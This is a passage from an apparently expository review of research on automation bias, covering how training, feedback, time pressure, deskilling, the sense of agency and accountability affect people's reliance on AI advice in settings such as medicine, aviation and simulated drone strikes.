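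The result is still a reason to be careful with short courses. If a little knowledge does make people more reliant on AI, an hour of slides could bring a cautious beginner to the level of knowledge at which people switch most often.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the aircraft task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, where students learn to work with AI. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had also attended university. The main analysis used the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer.

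| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong recommendation | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not follow a right recommendation | 44.4% | 45.1% |

These percentages are shares of all rounds in the analysis. In the rounds with wrong advice, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for differences in sex, age, practice scores and knowledge of AI. The cadets resisted wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice, which at first sight is what good training should achieve.

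The second row of the table may include rounds that it was meant to exclude. Kahn and colleagues say the analysis covers only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, and it contains 1,592 civilian rounds. That is close to the expected number of all civilian rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI agreed. If 702 people each played five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI, there would be about 1,560. The cadets' 516 rounds also match such a total. If the analysis did include rounds where the two agreed, it counted a cadet who kept a right answer that the AI had just confirmed as someone who failed to follow right advice. The 44% and 45% would then be poor measures of how willing either group was to accept correction.

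The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of training. The cadets had chosen a military career, got 77% of their practice rounds right compared with 52% for the civilians, and took part in 2025, whereas the civilians took part in 2022. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference.

The cadets may have learned to pay attention to whether an adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training", and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. For the civilians, the figures were almost equal, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Paying attention to test records is a good habit in an officer, but it could not improve accuracy in this experiment because the researchers made the advice right or wrong regardless of the description.

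Evidence from trained clinicians is less encouraging. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult ordinary ChatGPT advice on six written cases. The other half could consult advice that the researchers had altered to include errors in three of the cases. The group given the flawed advice scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the other group. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether it helped, but it did not fully protect them from errors in the advice.

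### Explanations and feedback

People have little chance of learning to recognise wrong AI advice if they never find out which advice was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis to see how much opportunity participants had to learn. The typical study was a single session of about 30 tasks with no practice. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave participants the right answers, and only three of those 10 examined how people's use of the AI changed over time.

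Berger and colleagues then compared studies with and without feedback. *g* again measures how far people with AI scored above or below the better of person or AI alone. Each interval has a 95% probability of containing the true average, according to their statistical model.

| Conditions | Number of results | Average *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
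| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| AI explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| AI explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

The difference between explanations with and without feedback is large, at 0.60, but its interval runs from 0 to 0.94. The estimate of +0.30 for explanations with feedback comes from only 24 results, and the true value could be zero or slightly negative. The evidence is stronger that explanations without feedback are associated with worse results. Where the AI gave no explanations, feedback did not appear to matter.

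Explanations and feedback might plausibly work together because an explanation gives people a sign to watch for, and feedback shows them whether that sign predicts correct answers. Suppose a program that assesses skin lesions explains its answers by citing the border or the colour. After 50 biopsy results, a doctor may notice that the program is usually right when it cites the border and often wrong when it cites the colour, because the clinic's lighting is poor. Without the biopsies, both explanations would sound equally convincing.

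But none of the 74 studies randomly gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others. Researchers who provide feedback may choose different tasks, or recruit people who care more about the result. Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis with each of the study characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, and the direction of the effects stayed the same. That makes some other explanations less likely but doesn't rule out differences that nobody recorded. Berger and colleagues describe their results as correlational and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

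*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new experiments appear, links explanations to larger gains from AI, measured against people working alone. When the AI performs better than the person, people can get these gains just by following it more often, as Mishra and colleagues' used-car buyers did, so this result need not contradict the findings above.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, 2026) ran some of the missing experiments. In one, 123 students answered 30 hard questions about science, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. For the first four discussions, the researchers instructed the assistant to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. After each of these discussions, the students gave a final answer and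 learned the correct one. The fifth discussion was about a question the student had been unsure about, and the assistant always argued against the student's own answer.

By then the students had learned, to some extent, how reliable their assistant was. An assistant that had always been right changed their minds in 95% of cases, compared with 80% for one that had been right half the time and 61% for one that had always been wrong. The last figure is surprisingly high, given that these students had just seen the assistant fail four times in a row.

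The students had not learned to tell whether the assistant was right in a particular discussion. In the fifth discussion, the assistant was right for about half of the students, whatever its record. It persuaded them in 76% of the cases where it was right and 82% of those where it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. The assistant with the perfect record persuaded students 96% of the time when it argued for something false. The discussion did not make students more accurate, as 51% of their answers were right before it and 47% were right afterward.

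When Jones and colleagues withheld feedback from another group, the assistant's record no longer affected whether it persuaded people. They then varied feedback within a single experiment and again found that people distinguished good assistants from bad ones only when they received feedback. Overall, helpful assistants persuaded people 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21% with feedback, compared with 38% and 48% without it. These results are much stronger evidence that feedback itself changes how people rely on AI than a comparison of different studies would be.

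It does not show that feedback produces synergy. Someone who learns only that an AI is better on average can match it by always deferring to it, but to do better than the AI, they need to learn which of its answers to doubt. Berger and colleagues also looked at how people changed during three studies with detailed records. People learned to follow an AI that was better than they were if they had informative signals to learn from. Following the AI can raise their scores considerably, but higher scores don't show whether they became better at catching its errors.

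Instructors can tell people about some of an AI's weaknesses, which they would otherwise have to discover themselves. Berger and colleagues cite an experiment by Rieger and others (2025) in which explaining an AI's weaknesses improved joint performance in a control task, where the situation keeps changing as people respond to it. Specific weaknesses are a more promising subject for a course than AI in general. An operator who is told that the AI does badly in fog knows when to doubt it, which she wouldn't learn from a general warning that it can make mistakes. To confirm that she has learned when to doubt it, a trial would have to show that she overrides the AI more often in fog but no more often in clear weather.

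### Losing the skill to check

All this assumes that people can still do the task themselves. If they lose that ability through relying on AI, they also lose the independent judgment they need to know when to question it. Suppose the person in the worked example drops from 75% accuracy to 65% while the AI stays at 90%. Only the person is then right in 65 cases, and only the AI in 315. To match the AI's accuracy, the person must now be nearly five times as likely to override it when it is wrong as when it is right, up from three times.

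The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to highlight possible growths. It looked at examinations the doctors performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after.

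Before the doctors began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they began using it, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The rate fell by six percentage points, with a confidence interval of about 1.6 to 10.5 points. If the doctors had become less attentive, they would have missed some growths that they would have found a few months earlier.

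Critics of the study point out that it compared two periods and had no group of doctors who never used AI. The workload also rose, from 795 patients to 1,382 in the same length of time when the AI-assisted examinations are included, and tired or hurried doctors may find fewer adenomas. The patients may have differed too. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it in the earlier period. Since AI usually raises detection, this suggests that something besides lost skill was lowering it.

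Three months is also a short time to lose a skill practised over thousands of examinations. Doctors who expect the software to highlight growths may instead search less actively when it is off, a change in habit that could happen faster and produce the same result. This would be a form of the problem Skitka found, and reminding doctors to search might correct it faster than retraining. A study that randomly assigned some doctors to regular sessions without AI could test both explanations. Until then, the Polish figures are weak evidence that the software made doctors worse, but they are a good reason to keep measuring how doctors perform without it.

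### What people can learn on the job

Training with feedback is easiest where answers arrive quickly and clearly. Many decisions on which people want a human to have the final say lack such feedback. A woman whose cancer was missed at screening may not learn of it for two years, and by then her radiologist has read thousands of other scans. The results of career or business advice also come late, as Jones and colleagues note, and depend on many other things besides the advice. Some personal and political questions never get a clear answer.

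People at work also get more feedback on some AI errors than on others. When software marks a harmless shadow and a radiologist orders a biopsy, she learns within days that the software was wrong. When it misses a tumour and she clears the patient, there is no biopsy to reveal the error. She could get better at dismissing false alarms while learning almost nothing about the cancers that she and the software both miss. Archived scans can show her years of these missed cancers in an afternoon.

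Rare AI failures remain hard to learn from even with perfect feedback. In the worked example, the person is right and the AI is wrong in 7.5% of cases. Someone who works through 30 cases, the median in the studies that Berger and colleagues examined, can expect to see about two of these and has a 10% chance of seeing none. If the AI's accuracy rises to 95%, the expected number falls to about one and the chance of seeing none rises to 32%.

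Updates make this worse. If a doctor needs to see 20 examples of the AI being wrong where she was right before she can recognise a pattern, she needs about 267 random cases with the 90% system. The 95% version that replaces it has different weaknesses, and she needs about 533 cases to learn them. At 40 archived cases a session, that takes 14 sessions, and the company may release another version before she has finished. Her instructors can shorten the work by choosing cases that the new version gets wrong, but they first have to run that version on the whole archive to find them.

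## Confidence and the sense of control in urgent decisions

A person who has studied hundreds of an AI's mistakes may still have only seconds to recognise the next one. Without time to work through the evidence again, she has to rely partly on how confident she feels. She may also feel that she made a decision when she only approved the AI's. To find out whether these feelings are reliable in an emergency, researchers have to measure them separately from whether the decision was right.

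### How researchers measure confidence

Experimenters usually ask people to rate their confidence, for example from 0 to 100, and check whether their overall confidence matches how often they are right. A triage nurse who says she is 80% sure in each of 100 cases should be right in about 80 of them. Experimenters also check whether her ratings are higher when she is right than when she is wrong.

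A nurse's average confidence can match her accuracy even if her ratings don't separate her right decisions from her wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. If she is right in 70 of 100 cases and always says she is 70% confident, her average confidence is accurate, but her ratings don't show which 30 cases to recheck. If she says 95% whenever she is right and 85% whenever she is wrong, she is overconfident, but a colleague could use her ratings to find every mistake. A single rating at the end of a session cannot show whether she is more confident when she is right.

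### Confidence in an AI that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured accuracy and confidence in three experiments with 1,372 people, and registered their predictions in advance. Participants worked on seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

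Participants with AI access could consult the chatbot GPT-4o as much or as little as they liked. For each puzzle, the researchers had secretly instructed it to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. It was therefore wrong about half the time.

| Share of puzzles answered correctly | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
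| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| Study 3, no incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Study 3, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

For Study 2, the two chatbot columns cover only people who used the chatbot at least twice, which makes its effect look larger than in the other studies.

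In Study 1, which had 359 participants, accuracy rose by 25.2 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by 14.3 points when it was wrong (the paper's abstract gives the fall as 15). People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed it 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

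The 79.8% probably overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves. The 14.3-point fall is a better measure of the harm. The error rate was also artificial, and participants could not know it in advance. If the chatbot had been right 90% of the time and people had used it in the same way, they would have got about 67% of the puzzles right (0.9 × 71.0 + 0.1 × 31.5), which is well above the 45.8% without it but well below the chatbot's 90%.

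Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65.3 to 77.0 out of 100, but average accuracy rose only from 45.8% to about 51%. If the confidence ratings are read as the percentage of answers people thought they had got right, people overestimated their accuracy by about 20 points without the chatbot and 26 points with it. Those who happened to receive more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident.

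In Shaw and Nave's Study 3, participants rated their confidence in each answer separately, and their ratings were only slightly higher when they were right. A rating 10 points higher went with 22% better odds of being correct, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 55%. However, people were about as confident on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong as on those where it was right. Their confidence was therefore almost no help in judging whether the chatbot was wrong, which matters most in deciding whether to override it.

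### What a deadline does

Study 2 randomly assigned about half of its 485 participants to a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle and counted unfinished answers as wrong. On the one puzzle that everyone attempted without the chatbot, the limit reduced accuracy by about 14 points. On the puzzles where the chatbot was available, accuracy fell by a similar 13 points, from 51.9% to 38.9%.

Shaw and Nave conclude that an accurate AI can protect people from the effects of time pressure. Regular users remained far more accurate with a correct chatbot than people without one, but they had chosen to rely on it and may also have differed from the others in other ways. When Shaw and Nave pooled the trials from all three studies, the time limit lowered scores by 13.5 points both in trials without the chatbot and in trials where it was right. An accurate AI thus raised people's scores under time pressure, but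 did not clearly reduce the effect of the time pressure itself.

Thirty seconds is also longer than some emergencies allow. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making during Human-AI Interaction* compares limits of 15 and four seconds in simulated drone strikes to test the hypothesis that people under more pressure rely too much on AI. Shaw and Nave's limit did not make people use the chatbot more often. They used it on 49.9% of puzzles with the limit and 53.9% without. With the limit, they followed the chatbot 67.4% of the time when it was right and 72.3% when it was wrong, so they showed no sign of telling good answers from bad. Without the limit, the figures were 80.3% and 74.6%, but the apparent loss of judgement under the limit could be due to chance.

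The time limit had a clearer effect on people who rejected wrong advice. Across Shaw and Nave's three studies, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong rejected its answer 27% of the time, and about three-quarters of those rejections led to the right answer. Under the time limit, they rejected it 20% of the time, and only three in ten of those rejections led to the right answer. Some of the others may have run out of time. In an emergency, someone who correctly doubts the AI may still be unable to find a better answer.

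People deciding in haste, like people who have lost skill, must be more selective about overriding the AI. If haste lowers the person's accuracy in the worked example from 75% to 60%, only the person is right in 60 of the 1,000 cases and only the AI is right in 360, so the required ratio rises from three to six.

Participants in Study 2 rated their confidence once, at the end, and the paper's main text does not compare the ratings of people with and without the time limit. People under the limit may therefore have known they were doing worse, or they may have felt as confident as ever.

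### Incentives and feedback

Study 3 had no time limit. Some of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They were better than the others at telling right advice from wrong. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others, and followed right advice 92.2% of the time, compared with 87.6%.

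But they also did much better without the chatbot, at 64.2% compared with 42.4%. They may have learned that the puzzles were full of traps, or just tried harder. Either way, they may have detected the chatbot's errors because they had become better at the puzzles. Wrong advice still lowered their score by nearly 19 points compared with working alone. The experiment combined money with feedback, so it cannot show which of the two mattered. Neither is easy to provide during an emergency, and Shaw and Nave did not test whether the benefit holds under a deadline.

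People who trusted AI more followed its wrong answers more often in Studies 1 and 2. However, participants answered the trust questions after the puzzles, so their answers may partly reflect how the session had gone. It is therefore unclear whether an employer could use a trust questionnaire to find the staff most at risk.

### Random advice about whom to kill

People will change a grave decision on an AI's advice even if the AI has no record of accuracy. In the first of two experiments in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people played drone operators. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight grey images for about two-thirds of a second each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants judged from memory which symbol it had shown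 and rated their confidence. They then heard a robot's opinion, judged again, and decided whether to fire a missile.

The robot had said it could process images but might make mistakes. In fact, it agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people changed their identification in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. It made no detectable difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen.

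By these figures, people abandoned about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones, so their first judgement contained useful information. Their confidence in it was also informative, averaging 66 among those who kept their first answer and 49 among those who switched. But people would have done much better by ignoring the robot.

Their confidence also responded to meaningless advice. People who kept their answer became 16 points more confident when the robot agreed and 9.5 points less confident when it disagreed. People who switched ended up about as unsure as they had been before, even though the decision was life-or-death in the game.

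People who thought the robot more intelligent were more likely to change their minds, which suggests that they wanted to be right and weren't just obeying. They received no feedback on their answers, so they could not discover that the robot's advice was worthless. The experiment also tested uncertainty more than urgency, because the images passed quickly but participants could take as long as they liked to decide.

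### How researchers measure the sense of agency

The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people how much control or responsibility they felt. The answers are easy to understand, but people may claim credit for successes, avoid blame for failures, or say what they think sounds proper.

A less direct method uses the perception of time. A person presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimates the interval. Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, explain that the interval seems shorter after a voluntary action than after an involuntary one, such as a finger movement triggered by a magnetic pulse to the brain. Researchers call this shortening "intentional binding" and treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. In an earlier experiment by Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, estimates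 averaged 367 milliseconds when people acted freely and 426 when they acted on orders.

Interval estimates and responsibility ratings can disagree because they measure different things. A cadet who fires on a computer's recommendation still presses the key himself, so the tone may seem to follow just as quickly as if he had chosen alone. But when he later rates how responsible he feels, he can take into account that the computer suggested the attack. Researchers also usually collect interval estimates after every action, but may ask about responsibility only once, after many decisions.

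Neither measure shows whether a person had control. People can feel in control of a system that would not have responded to their input, or feel that they have no control when they could have vetoed its decision.

### Responsibility in simulated drone strikes

In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) used both measures with 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. The cadets saw a grid showing their own side's troops and sometimes an enemy. If they left an enemy alone, it would kill five allies, but attacking it might kill allies nearby. For example, if 20 allies each had a 30% chance of dying in an attack, six would die on average, so fewer would die if the cadet held fire.

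In one block of trials, the cadets had only basic visual help. In another, the system also showed the risk to allies, and in a third it recommended whether to attack. On a scale from −100 to 100, the cadets rated their responsibility at an average of 84 with basic help, 72 with the risk display and 59 with recommendations. The interval measure did not change detectably.

The cadets' decisions did not get worse as they felt less responsible. They chose the option with the lower expected loss in 94.1% of trials with basic help and 95.8% with recommendations, a difference that could be due to chance. But the system always recommended the option with the lower expected loss, so the experiment could not show whether cadets who felt less responsible would have been slower to notice bad advice.

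A later experiment by Salatino and others, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), compared an aggressive AI, a conservative AI and no AI. Cadets again played drone operators, and the AI's advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult trials. Interval estimates indicated that the cadets had a stronger sense of agency in those trials than in the easier ones. They reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI.

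These two results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. The interval result compares hard decisions with easy ones, while the responsibility result compares working with an AI and working without one. The interval result therefore does not show that AI made the cadets feel more in control. It also went the other way in the 2023 experiment, where estimates were about 28 milliseconds longer in the difficult trials, indicating a weaker sense of agency. Stated responsibility fell with AI in both experiments, but the effect of moral difficulty on the interval measure remains unsettled.

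Other research suggests that automation can affect the interval measure too. Salatino and colleagues describe a flight simulation experiment by Berberian and others (2012) in which the more the system did for people, the weaker their sense of agency was. In another experiment, by Coyle and others (2012), a computer helped people point and click, and they kept their sense of control as long as the help stayed below a certain level. A system that only highlights a hazard may therefore preserve more of the sense of control than one that chooses the response.

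It is also harder to tell whether the AI has misled someone in realistic moral decisions. For *Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint on time pressure and AI advice, five military officers sorted 128 situations by moral difficulty. Five others then said whether they would attack in the 55 hardest. The researchers kept 15 situations in which at least one officer would have attacked, but the officers chose to attack only 20% of the time. An experiment with such cases can measure whether AI advice changes a decision, but it cannot score the decision as right or wrong because there is no agreed answer.

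### Can people learn to feel responsible?

If AI advice weakens the feeling of responsibility, an organisation might try to strengthen it through education. Experiments by Caspar and colleagues, which did not involve AI, offer some evidence that this is possible. Participants could earn money by giving another participant a painful electric shock. In some trials they chose freely whether to do so, and in others they followed an experimenter's orders.

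In the first study, civilian students estimated shorter intervals when they chose freely than when they obeyed. First-year officer cadets gave similar estimates in both conditions, apparently because their sense of agency was weaker even when they were free to choose. The second study compared 28 first-year cadets with 30 seniors, who had trained as officers for about five years, and 27 ordinary soldiers. Only the seniors, like the civilians in the first study, estimated shorter intervals when they chose freely.

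Caspar and colleagues suggest that the seniors' training restored their sense of agency, because officers learn to answer for their own actions and for the orders they give. Among the junior cadets, those who stayed had a weaker sense of agency than those who left, which counts against the alternative explanation that people with a weak sense of agency drop out before they become officers.

The evidence is still thin. Caspar and colleagues tested different people at different stages instead of following the same cadets for five years, and they call their conclusion about training tentative. When participants chose freely, senior cadets showed a statistically significant difference from soldiers but not from junior cadets. Senior cadets also had a master's degree, while soldiers needed only an elementary school certificate.

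Even if officer training strengthens the sense of agency, it may not make people better at resisting a wrong instruction. Caspar and colleagues could not test this because hardly anyone disobeyed in their experiments. An academy preparing officers for AI advice would have to check both whether they feel responsible and whether they reject bad recommendations.

### What people can prepare before the emergency

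None of these experiments involved working pilots or emergency doctors making decisions under a deadline with an AI adviser, so the results are only a rough guide to how such people should prepare. Three preparations seem worth considering, though the evidence for each is limited.

#### A first judgement

People can commit to an answer before they see the AI's. It would take an emergency doctor little time to write "aortic tear, 80% sure" while the software is still processing the scan. When the AI's answer arrived, she could check her note to see whether she was about to change her mind and how confident she had been.

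Recording a first judgement does not by itself prevent people from following the AI. Everyone in Holbrook and colleagues' experiment recorded one, and they still switched in most of the cases where the robot disagreed. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern among 62 US cadets who had worked with either a robot or a human adviser for three months. The cadets had to decide how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. After their first choice, the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty of the 62 changed their answer, in almost the same proportion for both kinds of adviser. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again.

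The dilemma had no correct answer, so these changes were not necessarily mistakes. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so making a judgement first may still have reduced the switching. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians scored about the same whether they gave their opinion before or after seeing the AI's, but it is unknown whether the order matters more in a real emergency.

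#### Conditions for overriding

A team can turn the warning signs from its training into a short list that anyone can check in a few seconds. For example, staff using a program that recommends treatment for sepsis might ignore its advice if the blood results belong to another patient or are more than six hours old. Without an agreed alternative treatment, they could end up like the people in Study 2 who correctly rejected the chatbot's answer but didn't know the right one.

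The hurried version of the worked example shows why such signs have to be specific. Suppose a sign appears in 30 of the 60 cases where only the person is right, and in 10 of the 360 where only the AI is. Overriding the AI whenever the sign appears raises the number of correct decisions from 900 to 920. A vague feeling of doubt might also arise in 30 of the 60 cases, but in 90 of the 360. Acting on it would lower the number to 840, even though the feeling is twice as likely to arise when only the person is right as when only the AI is.

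None of these experiments tested a list of this kind. The closest evidence comes from the experiment by Rieger and others, in which explaining an AI's weaknesses improved joint performance. Aviation's collision rule, which makes an exception for advice that would endanger the aircraft, shows that a profession can adopt such conditions, at least for a predictable system.

#### Rehearsed handovers

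People also need to practise taking over when the AI fails or when they decide to override it. Salatino and colleagues cite earlier research in which people lost track of the situation while automation was in control and performed worse after returning to manual control. A rehearsal can settle what signal starts the handover, who takes control, what that person does first, and how the others know the handover has happened. Airline pilots announce who is flying the aircraft so neither assumes the other is doing it.

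None of the experiments above tested whether rehearsal helps people take over from an AI adviser when time is short. A hospital could test this by giving some teams simulator practice and others only written instructions, then making the AI fail during a timed exercise. It could record how quickly each team noticed the failure, what the team did next, and how confident its members were that they were right. Staff who saw their confidence ratings beside the results would also learn how far to trust their own confidence when rushed.

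## Does accountability make decisions better?

A doctor who knows someone will question her about a decision may check the AI's advice more carefully, or she may pick whichever option is easier to defend. Which she does probably depends on what she has to answer for.

Suppose a hospital uses a program that recommends treatments for sepsis. The hospital could judge a doctor by the outcome, that is, by whether she chose the right treatment. This gives her a reason to use everything she knows, including the program's advice, but it also punishes her for bad luck. If the program is right in 90% of cases and nothing marks this one as unusual, following it is sensible, but she will still be wrong one time in ten.

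The hospital could instead judge how she made the decision, for example whether she confirmed that the blood results were recent and considered facts that nobody had entered into the system. She can do this well even if the patient dies. But if she has to record these checks on a form, she may learn to tick the boxes without thinking, because a ticked box doesn't show whether she did the check.

The hospital could instead judge her on whether she followed the program, since overrides are easy to count. If she has to give a written reason for each override but not for an approval, following the program is quicker and safer for her, even when she thinks it is wrong.

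### Experiments in simulated cockpits

In the 1990s, psychologists working with NASA tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports that people who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance were less prone to this bias in a simulated cockpit. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) apparently describes the same research, with one sample of students and one of commercial pilots. In both samples, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

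However, researchers cannot randomly assign how accountable people feel. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more, in which case making others feel accountable would not necessarily improve their checking.

A later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) is better evidence of cause and effect. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) reports that having to justify their strategies and results in simulated flights reduced participants' omission and commission errors and improved their overall performance. None of Skitka's training lessons had reduced omission errors.

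*Check the box!* (2023), a study of hiring decisions, specifies that the benefit came from making people accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This makes sense in a simulator with several simultaneous tasks, because a student accountable only for keeping the joystick on target would have had little reason to look at the gauges.

Professional pilots were harder to influence. In an experiment published in 1998, airline pilots flew simulated flights in modern computerised cockpits, and imposing accountability on them did not significantly change their performance. But pilots who said they felt more accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors.

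One possible explanation is that airline pilots already expect to answer for their flying, so an experimenter's instructions add little. If so, new accountability rules may help most in jobs where people do not yet expect to answer for their decisions.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* tested 52 students on simulated combat identification, where a mistake could mean firing on one's own side or missing an enemy. Some students had an automated aid that was 60% reliable, and others had one that was 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared when students were held accountable.

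This result is encouraging for people who work with a poor adviser. But it could also come from greater wariness of all advice, which could make decisions worse when the AI is usually better than its user.

The experimenter was present in most of this research, and people may behave differently when nobody in authority is watching. In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019), 40 people played a simulation in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how much they shared and in their scores, but not detectably in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. The differences may partly reflect a lack of effort by people who thought nobody was recording the game.

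Wilkins also cites a review by Lerner and Tetlock (1999), which found that accountability usually helps most when people learn of it before they decide and do not know what their audience thinks. At work, people often do know what their audience thinks. For example, if a hospital director has spent a year praising a program's accuracy, her doctors can guess that she will find it easier to excuse them for following the program than for overriding it.

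### Warnings, duties and bonuses

*Check the box!* compared a reminder of responsibility with a warning about errors. The 93 participants, mostly psychology students, played recruiters. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated the applicants. The researchers had planted three errors in each set of ratings. Two applicants had good ratings but did not meet an essential requirement, and one had a poor rating because the dashboard did not recognise an academic title.

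One group received only basic information about the dashboard. Another also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was therefore essential to check the ratings. The third read that European data protection law required them to check the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

| Average result | Basic information | Warning about errors | Reminder of responsibility |
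|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of their decisions, out of five | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning led people to open significantly more of the detailed pages and to rate their own decisions more highly, but they did not choose significantly better applicants. The reminder of responsibility did not significantly change any measure in the table. Yet people who received it agreed more strongly than the others that they had checked the ratings because they felt responsible. An employer who relied on their answers would have overestimated the reminder's effect on their behaviour.

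The task was also easy. Every group chose more than four of the five suitable applicants on average, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. People who opened more detailed pages tended to choose better applicants, which suggests that checking was useful, although more careful people may have both checked more and chosen better.

The researchers suggest that the reminder failed because people perform better when they answer for their process than when they answer for the outcome. But their instruction covered both. A ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand randomly assigned participants also provides evidence against this explanation. Participants accountable for getting forecasts right were more accurate than those accountable for how they reasoned, and the gap grew over time, although accountability for reasoning did lead people to share knowledge more effectively.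 The findings may conflict because people have time to learn which methods work over ten months but not during two short hiring tasks.

Paying people for accuracy is a mild form of outcome accountability, since they lose money if they are wrong. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked values an AI had extracted against tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports, and either accepted each value or flagged it as wrong. A bonus for high accuracy had no meaningful effect. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, people who received both payment and immediate feedback were better at rejecting wrong advice. The feedback may have mattered more than the money, but the two studies' tasks also differed in other ways.

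Requiring people to type the correct value after flagging an error had more effect than the bonus. They made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong values. A hospital that requires a written reason for every override, to increase accountability, could also end up with fewer corrections and more accepted errors. It could make the effort of overriding and approving more equal by also asking for a reason in a random sample of approvals.

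People's attitude to AI a week earlier was the best predictor of their performance in this experiment. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall. But, like Skitka's students with their gauges, they had a reliable source to check against.

### When jurors decide who is to blame

Doctors may have to defend a decision in court years later, and jurors may judge an error differently if the AI was right. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 members of the public. Participants read about radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality, and decided whether the radiologist was liable.

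In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the description mentioned no AI. The share was half when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it. Agreeing with an AI therefore helped the radiologist's defence only a little, while overruling one that was right hurt it much more.

A table shows how this could affect a doctor who has to decide whether to follow an AI:

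| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor follows the AI | Right decision, nothing to sue over | Wrong decision, about 50% of jurors blame the doctor |
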